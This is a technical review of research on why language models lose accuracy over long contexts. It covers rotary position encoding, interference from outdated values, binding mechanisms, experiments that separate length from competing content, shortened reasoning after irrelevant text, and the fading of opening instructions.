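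According to *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, slowing the rotations should help if the distance between related passages grows in proportion to the length of the text, as it roughly does in natural language. Slowing them can fail when a task depends on a fixed distance, such as finding the word directly after a name.

Developers can also choose a larger base before or during training. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (2024) derives a minimum base for each context length and warns that a model with too small a base may predict ordinary text well but fail to retrieve distant information. However, Oka and colleagues (2026) find in *Frequency Bands in RoPE* that a larger base improves performance within the training length but worsens it beyond that length.

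Another option is to remove some or all of the position encoding. Some models alternate RoPE layers with layers that have no position encoding and so can match content without rotation. Another method is to train a model with RoPE, remove the encoding, and then retrain the model briefly. Kimi K3 has no explicit position encoding because its fixed-size states fade with each token and so carry information about order.

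A model without position encoding can still learn positions from the causal mask. Hu and colleagues trained a HiLS model without the encoding on 8,000-token sequences and tested whether a small network could predict each token's position from its vectors. Between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, positions became easier to predict. Over the same steps, the average RULER score rose from 82.3 to 88.7 percent at 8,000 tokens but fell from 42.0 to 1.0 percent at 128,000. The model apparently came to rely on position patterns that held only within the training length.

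HoPE, an encoding that keeps the fast rotations and removes the slow ones, avoided this problem in the same design. Hu and colleagues used HoPE in all four attention designs they compared. HiLS still retrieved well at 512,000 tokens, 64 times its training length, but full attention had failed by 128,000, so keeping to angles seen in training did not protect it from dilution.

Other methods change the prompt or the attention shares instead of the encoding. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) lists methods that delete apparently unimportant tokens, mark important passages with tags or increase attention to selected tokens. Deletion can discard something a later question needs, and extra attention can only amplify a match that RoPE has already weakened. The paper proposes adjusting the positions to suit the question once it is known.

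## How similar items in the context interfere

Even when a passage is in a favourable position, a model can fail to retrieve it if other passages answer the same question. Suppose the contract sets the rent at $900 and three later amendments change it to $950, $980 and $1,020. When a model processes a question about the current rent, a head's query matches all four clauses because they are all about the rent. Interference occurs when the three outdated amounts keep the model from retrieving $1,020.

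In studies of interference, a key is the thing asked about ("rent") and a value is what the text assigns to it ("$1,020"). These keys are different from the vectors that a head compares with its query, which are called attention keys below.

Suppose the current rent's attention score is 2 higher than that of each of m rivals, and the rest of the text gets no attention:

share of the current rent = e² / (e² + m)

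| Rivals (m) | Share with a lead of 2 | Lead needed for half the attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| 99 | 0.07 | 4.6 |
| 399 | 0.02 | 6.0 |

The formula is the same as for dilution, but rivals such as the old rents are much harder to outscore than unrelated tokens. If a token in a clause about the roof scores 10 lower than the current rent, one rival receives as much attention as about 3,000 such tokens. Better content matching can widen the current rent's lead over the roof clause, but it helps little against the old rents, because their clauses differ from the current one mainly in their position in the text.

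*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves that unrelated text does not change the odds between the current value and a rival, as long as their scores stay the same. In the case with nine rivals, if neutral filler took half of a head's attention, the current rent's share would fall from 0.45 to about 0.23, and the rivals' combined share would also halve. But each additional rival lowers the current value's odds against the rivals as a group.

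A network can answer correctly even when the current rent gets a small share of the attention. With 99 old rents in the context, the current one still gets 7.4 times as much attention as any single old one, so a network that could pick the value with the most attention would be right. Guo and colleagues assume instead that the network copies each value with a probability equal to its share, which would cut accuracy from 88 percent with one old rent to 7 percent with 99. In real text the old values' scores vary, so one may also score higher than the current value.

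### A memory test borrowed from psychology

Psychologists have long studied this kind of competition by teaching people one answer to a cue and then a different answer to the same cue. Proactive interference occurs when the older answer disrupts recall of the newer one, and retroactive interference is the reverse. *Learning to Forget* (Xie, 2026) summarizes the main findings on proactive interference: it builds up as people study more material of one category, subsides when the category changes, and is related to working memory capacity.

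*Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) turned the procedure into a test for language models. The text is a stream of pairs such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: plunger". It has 46 keys, each with 3 to 400 values, and the model has to report the latest value of every key. The pairs are in random order, except that the same key never appears twice in a row. A key's latest value is therefore about 46 pairs from the end on average, which keeps it easy to find. With 400 values per key, the stream contains 18,400 pairs, and all but 46 are out of date.

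The models ranged from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, and testing ended in May 2025. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered a model's accuracy by about the same number of percentage points. There are about seven doublings between 3 and 400 updates, so a model that declined steadily from 100 percent to zero would lose about 14 points per doubling. Small models declined fastest, while the largest still had fairly high accuracy at 400 updates. The rival-share formula gives a similar curve if accuracy equals the share. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of rivals, the curve is S-shaped with a nearly straight middle.

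In most errors, the model returned an overwritten value. With few updates, models tended to give a value from just before the latest one, and as updates increased, they gave values from further back. At the highest loads, they often returned one of the earliest values, a word that never appeared in the stream, or nothing at all.

When the stream listed all the updates to one key before moving to the next, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to some number of updates and then dropped abruptly to almost zero. Wang and Sun write on their dataset page, *PI-LLM Bench* (posted under the username giantfish-fly), that most models with fewer than 600 billion parameters started confusing values after 50 to 100 updates per key, in streams of only 12,000 to 25,000 tokens. Competition in a single softmax would produce a gradual decline, so it can't explain this sudden drop by itself. The sequential order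 also moves most of the answers away from the end of the text. For instance, 45 blocks of other updates follow the first key's latest value.

Longer values caused the steepest decline. Wang and Sun kept 20 updates per key and built each value by joining several words. Lengthening the values from one word to ten brought every model's accuracy below 40 percent, and at 40 words most were close to zero. They think longer values use up more of a single limited capacity, much as longer words are harder for people to remember. But a longer value is also harder to copy without a mistake, even when no other values interfere.

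### Telling a model to forget

People can partly set aside outdated material when told to. Wang and Sun tested this in models by inserting an instruction to forget all previous updates to a key. With 100 updates, the instruction raised accuracy by less than 10 points, and it lowered accuracy for GPT-4.1 mini. Many of the wrong answers were now values from just before the instruction, as if it had marked them as important. Asking models to work out where the answers were didn't help. They could correctly state that the latest values were at the end and still report old ones.

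Imitating a finished conversation worked much better. About 120 updates before the end, the researchers inserted a question about the current values, a made-up reply and a new request introducing the remaining updates. With this change, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it otherwise did at 30 to 45. Accuracy still declined as updates accumulated, and the method suits only tasks where everything before the insertion has become irrelevant.

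Guo and colleagues found that reminding a model that a value is obsolete can make it more likely to answer with that value. They told each model, in effect, that "visual" had been the user's earlier learning preference and no longer applied. Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value in 14.8 percent of cases when this message came 20 to 32 messages before the question, and in 36.7 percent when it came 2 to 8 messages before. Both versions contained the same messages, so the difference must come from the placement. GPT-4o never gave an old value in either version.

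### What the fixed-length experiment isolates

A stream with more updates is also longer, so Wang and Sun ran an experiment that kept the length constant. The text always had 46 keys with either 125 or 350 updates each, and only the number of keys the model had to report varied. Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model from 2025, was right nearly 100 percent of the time when it had to report two keys and less than 5 percent when it had to report all 46. The other models' accuracy fell similarly.

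Neither input length nor a growing number of competing values can have caused this drop. Each key had 124 or 349 earlier values competing with its latest one, however many keys the model reported. If answers depended only on that competition, the percentage of correct answers would have stayed the same. Llama 4 Maverick's result with two keys shows that it could select the latest of at least 125 values.

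The number of answers grew, so a reply about 46 keys is about 23 times as long as a reply about two. The model has to switch from one key to the next without losing its place, and its own earlier answers, including any wrong ones, become part of the context. Wang and Sun conclude that the reported keys compete for a limited resource. That may be true, but the same results could come from difficulty in writing a long, exact list. Asking about the 46 keys one at a time, in separate runs on the same text, would distinguish between the two explanations.

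In a companion experiment, the stream contained only the keys that the model had to report, so it became longer as their number grew. Accuracy was nearly the same as with the fixed text. When a model had to report two keys, the fixed text contained at least 5,500 additional updates to 44 other keys, but these made little difference. This fits the expectation that items with different keys compete only weakly.

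### Is the limit universal?

Wang and Sun describe the decline as universal and suggest that transformers are inherently limited in their resistance to interference. They compare models using an endurance score, the area under the curve of a model's accuracy against the logarithm of the number of updates. Among 30 open models, larger ones had significantly higher scores, while the length of the context window had no detectable effect. Size and window length together explained 26 percent of the variation in scores.

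The regression excluded reasoning models because they took more than 200 seconds per task and most of their runs did not finish. In a separate comparison of four models with and without reasoning, only one did better with it. Those runs covered at most about 100 updates because reasoning used up the models' output limits. On the dataset's page, Wang and Sun extend their claim to GPT-5 and Grok-4.

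Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, repeated the test with 46 keys on 39 models, the newest from 2025. Average accuracy on the latest values fell from 94 percent with three values per key to 3 percent with 300. On a similar endurance score with a maximum of about 188, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 170, GPT-5 scored 99, and o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 22. All these models lost accuracy, but Claude 4.5 Opus kept most of its accuracy over a range in which others failed completely.

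The score of 22 may not measure interference. A model would score about 22 if it had perfect accuracy with three values per key and zero accuracy with ten or more. Yet when the question asked for the first value of each key, o1 was right every time, even with 300 values per key. Incomplete answers could produce this pattern as easily as competition from old values.

Chattaraj and Raj also found that model size did not predict resistance to interference, contrary to Wang and Sun's finding. Their evidence is weak because they had to estimate the size of the commercial models. For example, they listed both GPT-5 and its smallest version, GPT-5-nano, at 2.5 trillion parameters.

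Guo and colleagues asked for one value instead of 46, which removes the need for a long reply. Each of 36 scenarios described a record, such as a meeting room or a delivery route, whose identifier changed 256 times over 384 exchanges between a user and an assistant. In the control, neutral text replaced the earlier identifiers. The table shows the number of answers of each kind.

| Model | Latest value | Old value | Correct in the control |
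|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 32 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 | 2 | 35 |

The older models fail almost completely, whereas GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro make no mistakes. Reasoning probably explains much of the difference, since the first two models could write only one sentence before answering and the other three could think at length. GPT-5 has a perfect score here but a middling one on the 46-key test. The wording and settings differed, but this again suggests that much of the difficulty of that test comes from reporting so many keys at once. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect MRCR scores, with eight identical requests in up to a million tokens, are further evidence against a fixed limit at a small number of similar items.

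In small models, interference appears even in very short texts. *Compress and Forget* (Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati, 2026) used prompts of at most a few hundred tokens in which one attribute of a person, such as mood or occupation, changed repeatedly. Qwen2.5-7B was right at least 96 percent of the time with up to 32 updates and 81 percent of the time with 64. Mistral-7B was right 44 percent of the time with only 16. Storing the models' weights with 4 bits per number instead of 16, a common way to save memory, reduced accuracy further, to 68 percent for Qwen at 64 updates and 37 percent for Mistral at 16. This compression did not reduce accuracy when the values were numbers instead of words.

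Accuracy depends on the prompt's format as well as the number of rivals. In another test by Guo and colleagues, the same Qwen model was only 51 percent accurate with eight old values in a 20-line prompt. That prompt used numbers as values and placed unrelated lines among the updates. Any claim that a model can handle a certain number of rivals therefore applies only to the format tested.

### Harder histories

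The newest models in Guo and colleagues' study often failed at a more complicated task. They read logs of 2,048 operations that moved parcels or software packages among 16 slots, then had to say what one slot contained at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Opus's replies were cut off at the output limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when the prompt listed the final contents.

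All 13 of Opus's completed wrong answers named something that had been in the slot earlier, which the researchers count as using an outdated state. But after so many moves, almost every item has probably been in almost every slot, so nearly any wrong answer would fit that description. In one failure they examined, Opus traced the item back correctly through 210 moves and then misread a single operation. This looks more like errors accumulating during state tracking than a similar item outscoring the right answer.

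When the latest facts appear explicitly in the text, recent reasoning models mostly use them. Guo and colleagues gave four such models histories of changing requirements and asked them to book venues or schedule sessions. Each model chose the best option in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The remaining replies were missing, cut off or invalidly formatted, and no scorable reply relied on an outdated requirement.

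### How models bind values to keys

A model that reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" has to connect "pie" with Ann and not with Pete to answer a question about Ann, which researchers call binding. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model adds the same internal tag to the vectors of a name and its attribute, and later retrieves the attribute whose tag matches. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that the vectors also record the order in which items appeared, and that altering this record changes how the model binds them.

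Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, identify three ways models retrieve such an item: by its place in the list, by the name it belongs to, and by a direct pointer to the answer. To separate them, they copied the last token's internal vector from a model's run on one text into its run on another, having designed the texts so that each mechanism would then lead to a different answer. In lists of 20 groups, the place in the list determined the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of the answers, and many of the rest came from neighbouring groups. A formula combining all three mechanisms closely predicted the models' output.

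These lists never used a name twice. In a stream of updates, every value has the same name, so the model can't find the latest one by name and has to rely on order. If it represents order as imprecisely as in the middle of those lists, it will tend to confuse neighbouring updates, much as Wang and Sun observed at low loads. Without any information about order, it could only guess, and with 256 old values its chance of being right would be one in 257.

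Rotary encoding does not reliably indicate order, because a change in distance alone can reverse which of two items a head scores higher. Guo and colleagues show that this can happen even when the items differ only in position. A trained model can learn to compensate, but it has to do so while also learning to match content.

Studies disagree about which old value models most often return by mistake. Chattaraj and Raj found that with three values per key, wrong answers came mostly from early positions. In Guo and colleagues' tests, wrong answers were mostly recent values. GPT-4o made seven errors with 64 old values, and each time it gave one of the two most recent old values. A general preference for early text therefore can't explain every case of interference.

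Models seem to keep old values alongside new ones rather than replace them. *Lost with a Map* (2026) reports that both stay accessible at the places in a dialogue where they first appeared. Blocking attention to the passage that introduced a relevant value reduced accuracy in eight models from 47–61 percent to 20–24 percent, while blocking other passages of the same length made almost no difference. The models evidently attend to the original statements when they answer, so they have to select among them each time.

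Guo and colleagues found that this choice can go wrong even when the right value is available. They trained a simple classifier to predict the current value from a model's final internal vector. When Qwen2.5-7B had answered with an old value, the classifier still gave the current one an average probability of 85 percent. This doesn't prove that the model could use the information, since the classifier learned its own way of reading the vector.

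The researchers also tested whether the attention keys of the earlier updates cause the error in Qwen. For each of 120 failed prompts, they gave the earlier updates different names so that they no longer competed, and the model answered correctly. They then copied the earlier updates' attention keys from the successful run into the failed one. On average, this closed 49 percent of the gap between the two runs in how strongly the model favoured the current value over the old one. Copying the current value's attention key made the result worse. Much of the failure therefore came from how well the old values matched the query, not from a poor match with the current one.

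Raising the current value's attention scores and lowering those of its rivals also corrected many answers. In five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, accuracy rose from a range of 5 to 47 percent to a range of 81 to 95 percent. The method relied on a separate program in which the current value was already identified, so it tests the explanation more than it offers a practical remedy. A simpler version, which changed the scores by a fixed amount, corrected only 13 of 491 errors in which Qwen2.5-14B gave an old value.

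## Length or competing content: experiments that separate the two

A longer text usually contains more passages that resemble the evidence, so rivals and distractors might account for context rot by themselves. Alternatively, length might do harm even when nothing in the added text competes with the evidence. Removing conflicting and near-duplicate passages should be enough if competition does the damage, but if length itself is the problem, every additional page does some harm.

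An early controlled test, *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024), used true-or-false questions that require two facts. For example, one paragraph places a man in John's living room, another says that the room has a marble floor, and the question is whether the man is in a marble-floored room. The researchers kept the facts the same and added irrelevant text until the input reached 3,000 tokens. Across five models, including GPT-4, average accuracy fell from 92 to 68 percent.

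Competing content explains this result poorly. In most of the models, adding extracts from books lowered accuracy more than adding paragraphs from the same task, even though those paragraphs look more like the evidence. Accuracy fell even when the added text only repeated the two relevant paragraphs, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less accuracy in that case.

### Hiding the added text

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to remove competition altogether. They put the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, with up to 30,000 tokens of filler in between. They then masked the filler so that it received no attention, but still counted its tokens in the position numbers. The model could attend only to the tokens of the original short problem, but the evidence was much further from the question.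 This design prevents both dilution and interference from the filler.

Accuracy still fell in two open models on all four tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without filler and with 30,000 masked tokens.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0 → 47.0 | 66.0 → 32.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 86.1 → 66.5 | 64.5 → 49.4 |
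| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 62.8 → 41.7 | 53.8 → 42.0 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 57.3 → 7.3 | 34.8 → 26.9 |

The paper's title refers to a separate check with visible filler. When asked to recite each problem from a 30,000-token input, Llama copied 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems exactly, yet its MMLU accuracy fell by 24.2 points. Because the model recited and solved the problems in different runs, this shows that it could copy them on request, but not that it retrieved every detail while solving them.

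When the filler is masked, only position changes. Du and colleagues link the losses to the positions that models see most often in training, where long distances are rare. But a masked gap differs from an ordinary long distance because, in normal text, a token 30,000 positions away always comes with thousands of nearer ones, so a model never learns to read across a gap with no visible tokens.

Some of the paper's results suggest that the gap itself does harm. On HumanEval, Llama lost 50 points with 30,000 masked tokens but only 19.4 with the same number of visible spaces. If masking measured the effect of length alone, the visible spaces should have lowered the score at least as much. Mistral showed the opposite pattern on GSM8K, losing 15.1 points with masking and 30 with spaces.

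The researchers also put the spaces before the evidence, which kept the evidence next to the question. Llama still lost up to 20 points and Mistral up to 17, so distance can't be the whole explanation.

Commercial models did better with spaces. With 30,000 spaces between the evidence and the question, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K, 3.1 on HumanEval and 1.0 on MMLU, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on GSM8K. But an older Claude Sonnet model dropped from 82.2 to 14.6 percent on MMLU. That is below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer.

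### The same filler, visible and masked

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) added the comparison that the masking experiment lacked. Each text contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", and the model had to complete the same sentence at the end. Liu kept the length and the position of the evidence constant and changed only the surrounding text, which was either neutral filler (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), the same filler masked, or more sentences about secret codes.

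Qwen2.5-1.5B was 96 to 99 percent accurate at 32,000 tokens with visible neutral filler. Masking the random numbers lowered accuracy by 46 points, to 52 percent. When the context contained sentences about other codes, accuracy was between 11 and 21 percent at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

The evidence was the same distance from the question with visible filler as with masked filler, so distance alone can't explain the 46-point difference. Masking evidently does some harm of its own, so its effect doesn't measure the effect of length alone. Masking did much less harm in the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B.

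This doesn't refute the earlier finding of losses on reasoning tasks. Liu repeated the masking experiment on MMLU with Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5-7B and found similar losses, of 11 to 18 points at 30,000 masked tokens. But Liu did not test visible filler on MMLU beyond 4,000 tokens, so it remains unclear how much of those losses comes from the gap.

### Failed attention or an ambiguous question?

Liu also measured attention in five models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. For each model, Liu chose the eight heads that attended most to the evidence in a short text, then recorded in every trial what share of their attention went to the evidence. The logarithm of this share explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in how far the model's probability for the correct code fell, while the logarithm of the text's length explained only 2 to 8 percent. Liu concludes that context rot in retrieval is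 a competition for attention.

A simpler explanation accounts for much of the loss. The subjects of the added sentences came from a list of 51 nouns, so some of these sentences gave the river a different code. A text of 2,048 tokens contained 3.2 such sentences on average, and one of 32,000 contained about 50. Nothing showed which code was correct, so even a perfect reader would have to guess.

Having to make that guess sets a minimum for the model's average loss. Liu defines the loss as the fall in the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct code, so a loss of 0.69 means the probability has halved. With n rivals, the model must divide a total probability of at most one among n + 1 equally plausible codes. If it is almost certain of the code in a short text, its average loss must therefore be at least about ln(n + 1). The table compares this minimum with the losses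 of Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens.

| Rivals | Minimum loss from ambiguity | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.37 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 2.24 |
| 3 | 1.39 | 2.48 |
| 4 | 1.61 | 2.71 |
| 5 | 1.79 | 3.26 |

Ambiguity accounts for about half of the loss, or slightly more, in each row with rivals. The rest need not come from failed attention either. A model that gives 93 percent of the probability to one of two codes, chosen at random, would have an average loss of 1.37, which matches the measured figure for one rival. Ambiguity explains a larger share of the loss in longer texts. At 32,000 tokens, sharing the probability equally among all the codes would give a loss of about 3.9, and the median loss was 4.76.

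The scores of 11 percent or more that Liu reports at 32,000 tokens don't fit, because a random choice among the codes would be right only about 2 percent of the time. Either something in the text made the evidence stand out, or the scoring gave credit for partly correct codes.

Ambiguity also weakens the argument from attention. A perfect reader given several codes for the river would attend to all of them, so the share of attention on the evidence and the probability of the correct answer would both fall without any failure. Liu acknowledges that the evidence is correlational, because the study never changed the attention shares to see what would happen. The experiment by Guo and colleagues, which copied attention keys between runs, gives better evidence that competing values cause errors, since its prompts identified the current value.

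The effect nearly disappeared when texts contained no rivals, only codes for other nouns. The five models lost 0.02 to 0.34 on average, and accuracy stayed at 97 percent or higher. Attention explained only 2 to 10 percent of the variation in these losses. Their small size fits the finding in "Unable to Forget" that thousands of updates to other keys made little difference. However, Liu could measure losses without rivals only up to 2,048 tokens, because every text of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival.

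### Distractors that leave one right answer

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, largely avoided this ambiguity by keeping the input length constant and varying the fraction of the surrounding text that consisted of distractors. To find distractors, they took questions from four existing collections and used keyword search to retrieve Wikipedia passages on the same subject as each question. They had GPT-4o mini check these passages and discarded any that contained the answer, so that only the original passage answered the question. The rest of the surrounding text was either a repeated sentence about grass and sky or random Wikipedia passages.

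The first distractors lowered accuracy the most. At 128,000 tokens, with the repeated sentence as filler, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 87.0 percent of the questions from the Natural Questions collection. Its accuracy fell to 72.5 percent when a tenth of the surrounding text was distractors and to 62.0 percent when all of it was, so the first tenth caused 58 percent of the loss. The accuracy of the larger Qwen3-Next-80B fell from 91.5 to 84.5 and then 77.5 percent. At this length, however, even a tenth of the text is about 100 passages.

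The share formula explains why the curve flattens. In the heads that retrieve the evidence, distractors scored 5.83 higher on average than the repeated sentence, so one distractor token receives as much attention as about 340 filler tokens. When distractors make up a tenth of the text, they take 97 percent of the attention that goes to the surrounding passages. If accuracy were proportional to the evidence's share of attention, nearly all the loss in accuracy would occur as distractors increased from zero to a tenth of the text. The logarithm of that share would complete about 61 percent of its fall over the same range, which is much closer to what happened to Llama.

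Gao and colleagues also sharpened the softmax in the trained Llama model by dividing the scores by 0.9, which lowered accuracy at every proportion of distractors. A similar adjustment had restored retrieval in the models that Hu and colleagues tested beyond their training length. Sharpening may help when attention is spread too thinly over an unfamiliar length, but it does not reliably help a model reject similar passages.

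In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) tested how competing content affects two small models, Phi-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Each input had one 50-word extract with the answer and 19 without it. In one version, all 19 ranked high in a keyword search for the question. In the other, the researchers replaced 15 of them with low-ranking extracts, which left the length almost unchanged.

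Replacing most of the strong distractors raised the share of exactly correct answers from 24.5 to 30.5 percent for Phi-2 and from 22.0 to 26.5 percent for Qwen, although Qwen's gain could be due to chance. Given only the extract with the answer, Phi-2 scored 52.5 percent and Qwen 51.5 percent, so the replacement recovered only about a fifth of Phi-2's loss. Much of the remaining loss may have come from the four strong distractors that were left, as the results of Gao and colleagues would suggest, or from the additional text. With 80-word extracts, Qwen's gain in exact answers disappeared.

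Larger models can also suffer from competition at a fixed length. *More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) compared inputs of two to 20 Wikipedia documents, extending the documents when there were fewer of them to keep the total length the same. More documents on related subjects lowered the scores of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 by up to 10 percent but did not affect Qwen2. When the additional documents were random, the largest version of each model did better with more of them. Ghaffari and colleagues also kept length fixed in tests of three models, and found that distractors did the most harm when they had the same format as the evidence.

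### The cost of neutral text in retrieval

The experiments by Gao and colleagues also test visible filler at longer lengths than Liu did. The table shows accuracy with no distractors as the input grows from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each figure comes from 200 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Natural Questions and TriviaQA mostly require a single fact, whereas HotpotQA questions require combining several.

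| Model | Filler | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Repeated sentence | 93.0 → 91.5 | 99.5 → 99.5 | 88.5 → 90.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Random passages | 94.0 → 91.5 | 98.0 → 98.0 | 85.0 → 69.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Repeated sentence | 89.0 → 87.0 | 97.0 → 96.0 | 86.5 → 70.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random passages | 88.5 → 82.5 | 97.5 → 93.5 | 80.0 → 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Repeated sentence | 84.5 → 68.0 | 89.0 → 81.0 | 75.5 → 68.5 |
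| Qwen2.5-7B | Random passages | 78.5 → 44.5 | 88.5 → 42.5 | 71.0 → 24.5 |

Neutral text barely lowers the largest model's performance when the question requires one fact. Qwen2.5-7B's performance drops far more, even when the added text is a repeated sentence that can hardly compete with the evidence. Random passages do more harm than the repeated sentence, perhaps because a few happen to match the question.

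Another comparison holds the amount of competing text roughly constant. Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.0 percent on Natural Questions with 128,000 tokens, a fifth of them distractors and the rest random passages. It scored 74.0 percent with 32,000 tokens that were all distractors, although the shorter input contained slightly more distractor text. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 35.5 to 55.0 percent, but Qwen3-Next-80B rose only from 82.0 to 84.0. Removing about 100,000 tokens of unrelated text helped the two smaller models considerably, which Liu's conclusion would not predict.

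Gao and colleagues also shortened inputs while keeping the proportion of distractors the same, and accuracy rose. They attribute the gain to length. But the shorter inputs also had fewer distractors, and the number of distractors affects softmax attention, so this experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of competing content.

When the task is to find a single fact, Liu is right about strong models but only partly right about weak ones. Rivals and close distractors cause most of the accuracy loss in models that handle neutral text well. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters can also lose accuracy from unrelated text alone, at least when it fills most of a 128,000-token window.

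### Reasoning after irrelevant text

Competition explains less when a model has to solve a problem. In Liu's own MMLU results, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 59.1 percent of the questions correctly with no filler and 57.5 percent with about 4,000 tokens of visible neutral text. With the same amount of whitespace, accuracy dropped to 36.0 percent, although 2,000 tokens of whitespace did no harm. Spaces contain nothing that could compete with the question, and neutral text of the same length did little damage, so neither competition nor length alone explains the drop. Long runs of spaces are probably unfamiliar to the model, so the whitespace experiments by Du and colleagues may partly measure the effect of unfamiliar input.

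Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) used ordinary prose and newer models in *Reasoning Shift*. They put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, before each of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems. The whole problem came at the end, so the models didn't have to find anything in the long text. The table shows accuracy and the average number of tokens each model wrote while reasoning.

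| Model | Accuracy alone | After Shakespeare | Reasoning tokens alone | After Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73.8% | 64.0% | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | 29,615 | 23,380 |

The content of the added text made little difference. When the researchers replaced Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and their proofs, GPT-OSS-120B scored 63.5 percent and Qwen3.5-27B 68.0 percent, almost the same as with Shakespeare. If similarity to the problem caused the loss, the lemmas should have lowered the scores more.

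The models mainly cut back on checking their work. On easier problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer after about 700 tokens with the added text and about 800 without it, but with the added text it stopped much sooner after that answer. To test whether the context caused this, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from finished chains of reasoning and let the model continue. It ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21 percent of the time with no added text and 46 percent of the time after 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the difference must come from the context.

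Shorter reasoning is probably not the only cause of the errors. Rodionov and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter model on problems preceded by irrelevant text. The model's reasoning was then almost as long with 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare before the problem as without them, but its accuracy on a set of easier mathematics problems still fell from 96.1 to 93.8 percent. The shortening of reasoning also does not depend only on context length, since a few hundred irrelevant tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning by 18 percent. The researchers did not identify a mechanism.

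In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) removed irrelevant text from BABILong problems of up to 32,000 tokens, keeping every relevant sentence and cutting the input to about a quarter of its length. Accuracy rose from 19.6 to 27.9 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 32.5 to 42.9 percent for Sonnet 4.6. It hardly changed for Opus 4.7 (about 73 percent) and GPT-5.5 (about 94 percent). Half of the problems had at most 2,000 tokens before the cut, so the averages may hide a larger effect on the longest ones. Even after the cut, Opus 4.7 got more than a quarter of the problems wrong, and the removed text can't have caused those errors.

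Together, these studies suggest that length modestly reduces reasoning accuracy in a way that competing content does not explain. Unrelated prose lowered all five models' accuracy on the olympiad problems by 2.5 to 9.8 points. The size of the drop depends on the model and the task, and none of these experiments suggests that each added token lowers accuracy by a fixed amount.

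## Loss of coherence in long conversations and long outputs

A long conversation or multi-step task, unlike a fixed document, includes the model's own replies, so a mistake in one reply can affect all the later ones. The model can then lose coherence, meaning that it drops an instruction, contradicts an earlier fact, repeats finished work or abandons its goal.

Suppose a landlord asks an agent to draft 40 leases in plain English, all with the same deposit. By the thirtieth lease, the agent may have slipped back into legal jargon or changed the deposit. It may also redo a finished lease, or report that the job is complete when ten leases are missing. A needle test could miss all of these failures.

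Such failures can arise in at least three ways. The opening instructions may lose influence as the text grows, the model may build on its own earlier mistakes, and a summary that replaces part of a long session may omit something the model needs later.

### How an opening instruction fades

Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, measured how long a prompt leaves a trace in a model's internal vectors. Each test used two different prompts followed by the same human-written passage, so any difference between the vectors in the two runs came from the prompts. After t tokens of the passage, the difference was roughly proportional to t^−α, with α between about 0.55 and 0.7 in all but the first layers of trained models. With α at 0.6, a passage ten times as long leaves about a quarter of the difference, and one a hundred times as long leaves about 6 percent. The difference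 faded at the same rate whether the prompts were unrelated sentences or sentences that differed in one word.

Dilution seems to cause much of this fading. When Xiang raised the attention scores of the prompt's tokens enough to cancel dilution, the fading stopped or reversed. A milder boost made models follow instructions more closely, but they also began to echo the instruction in their replies. In multi-turn conversations, the improvement was only a trend, and a constant boost worked as well as one that grew with the text.

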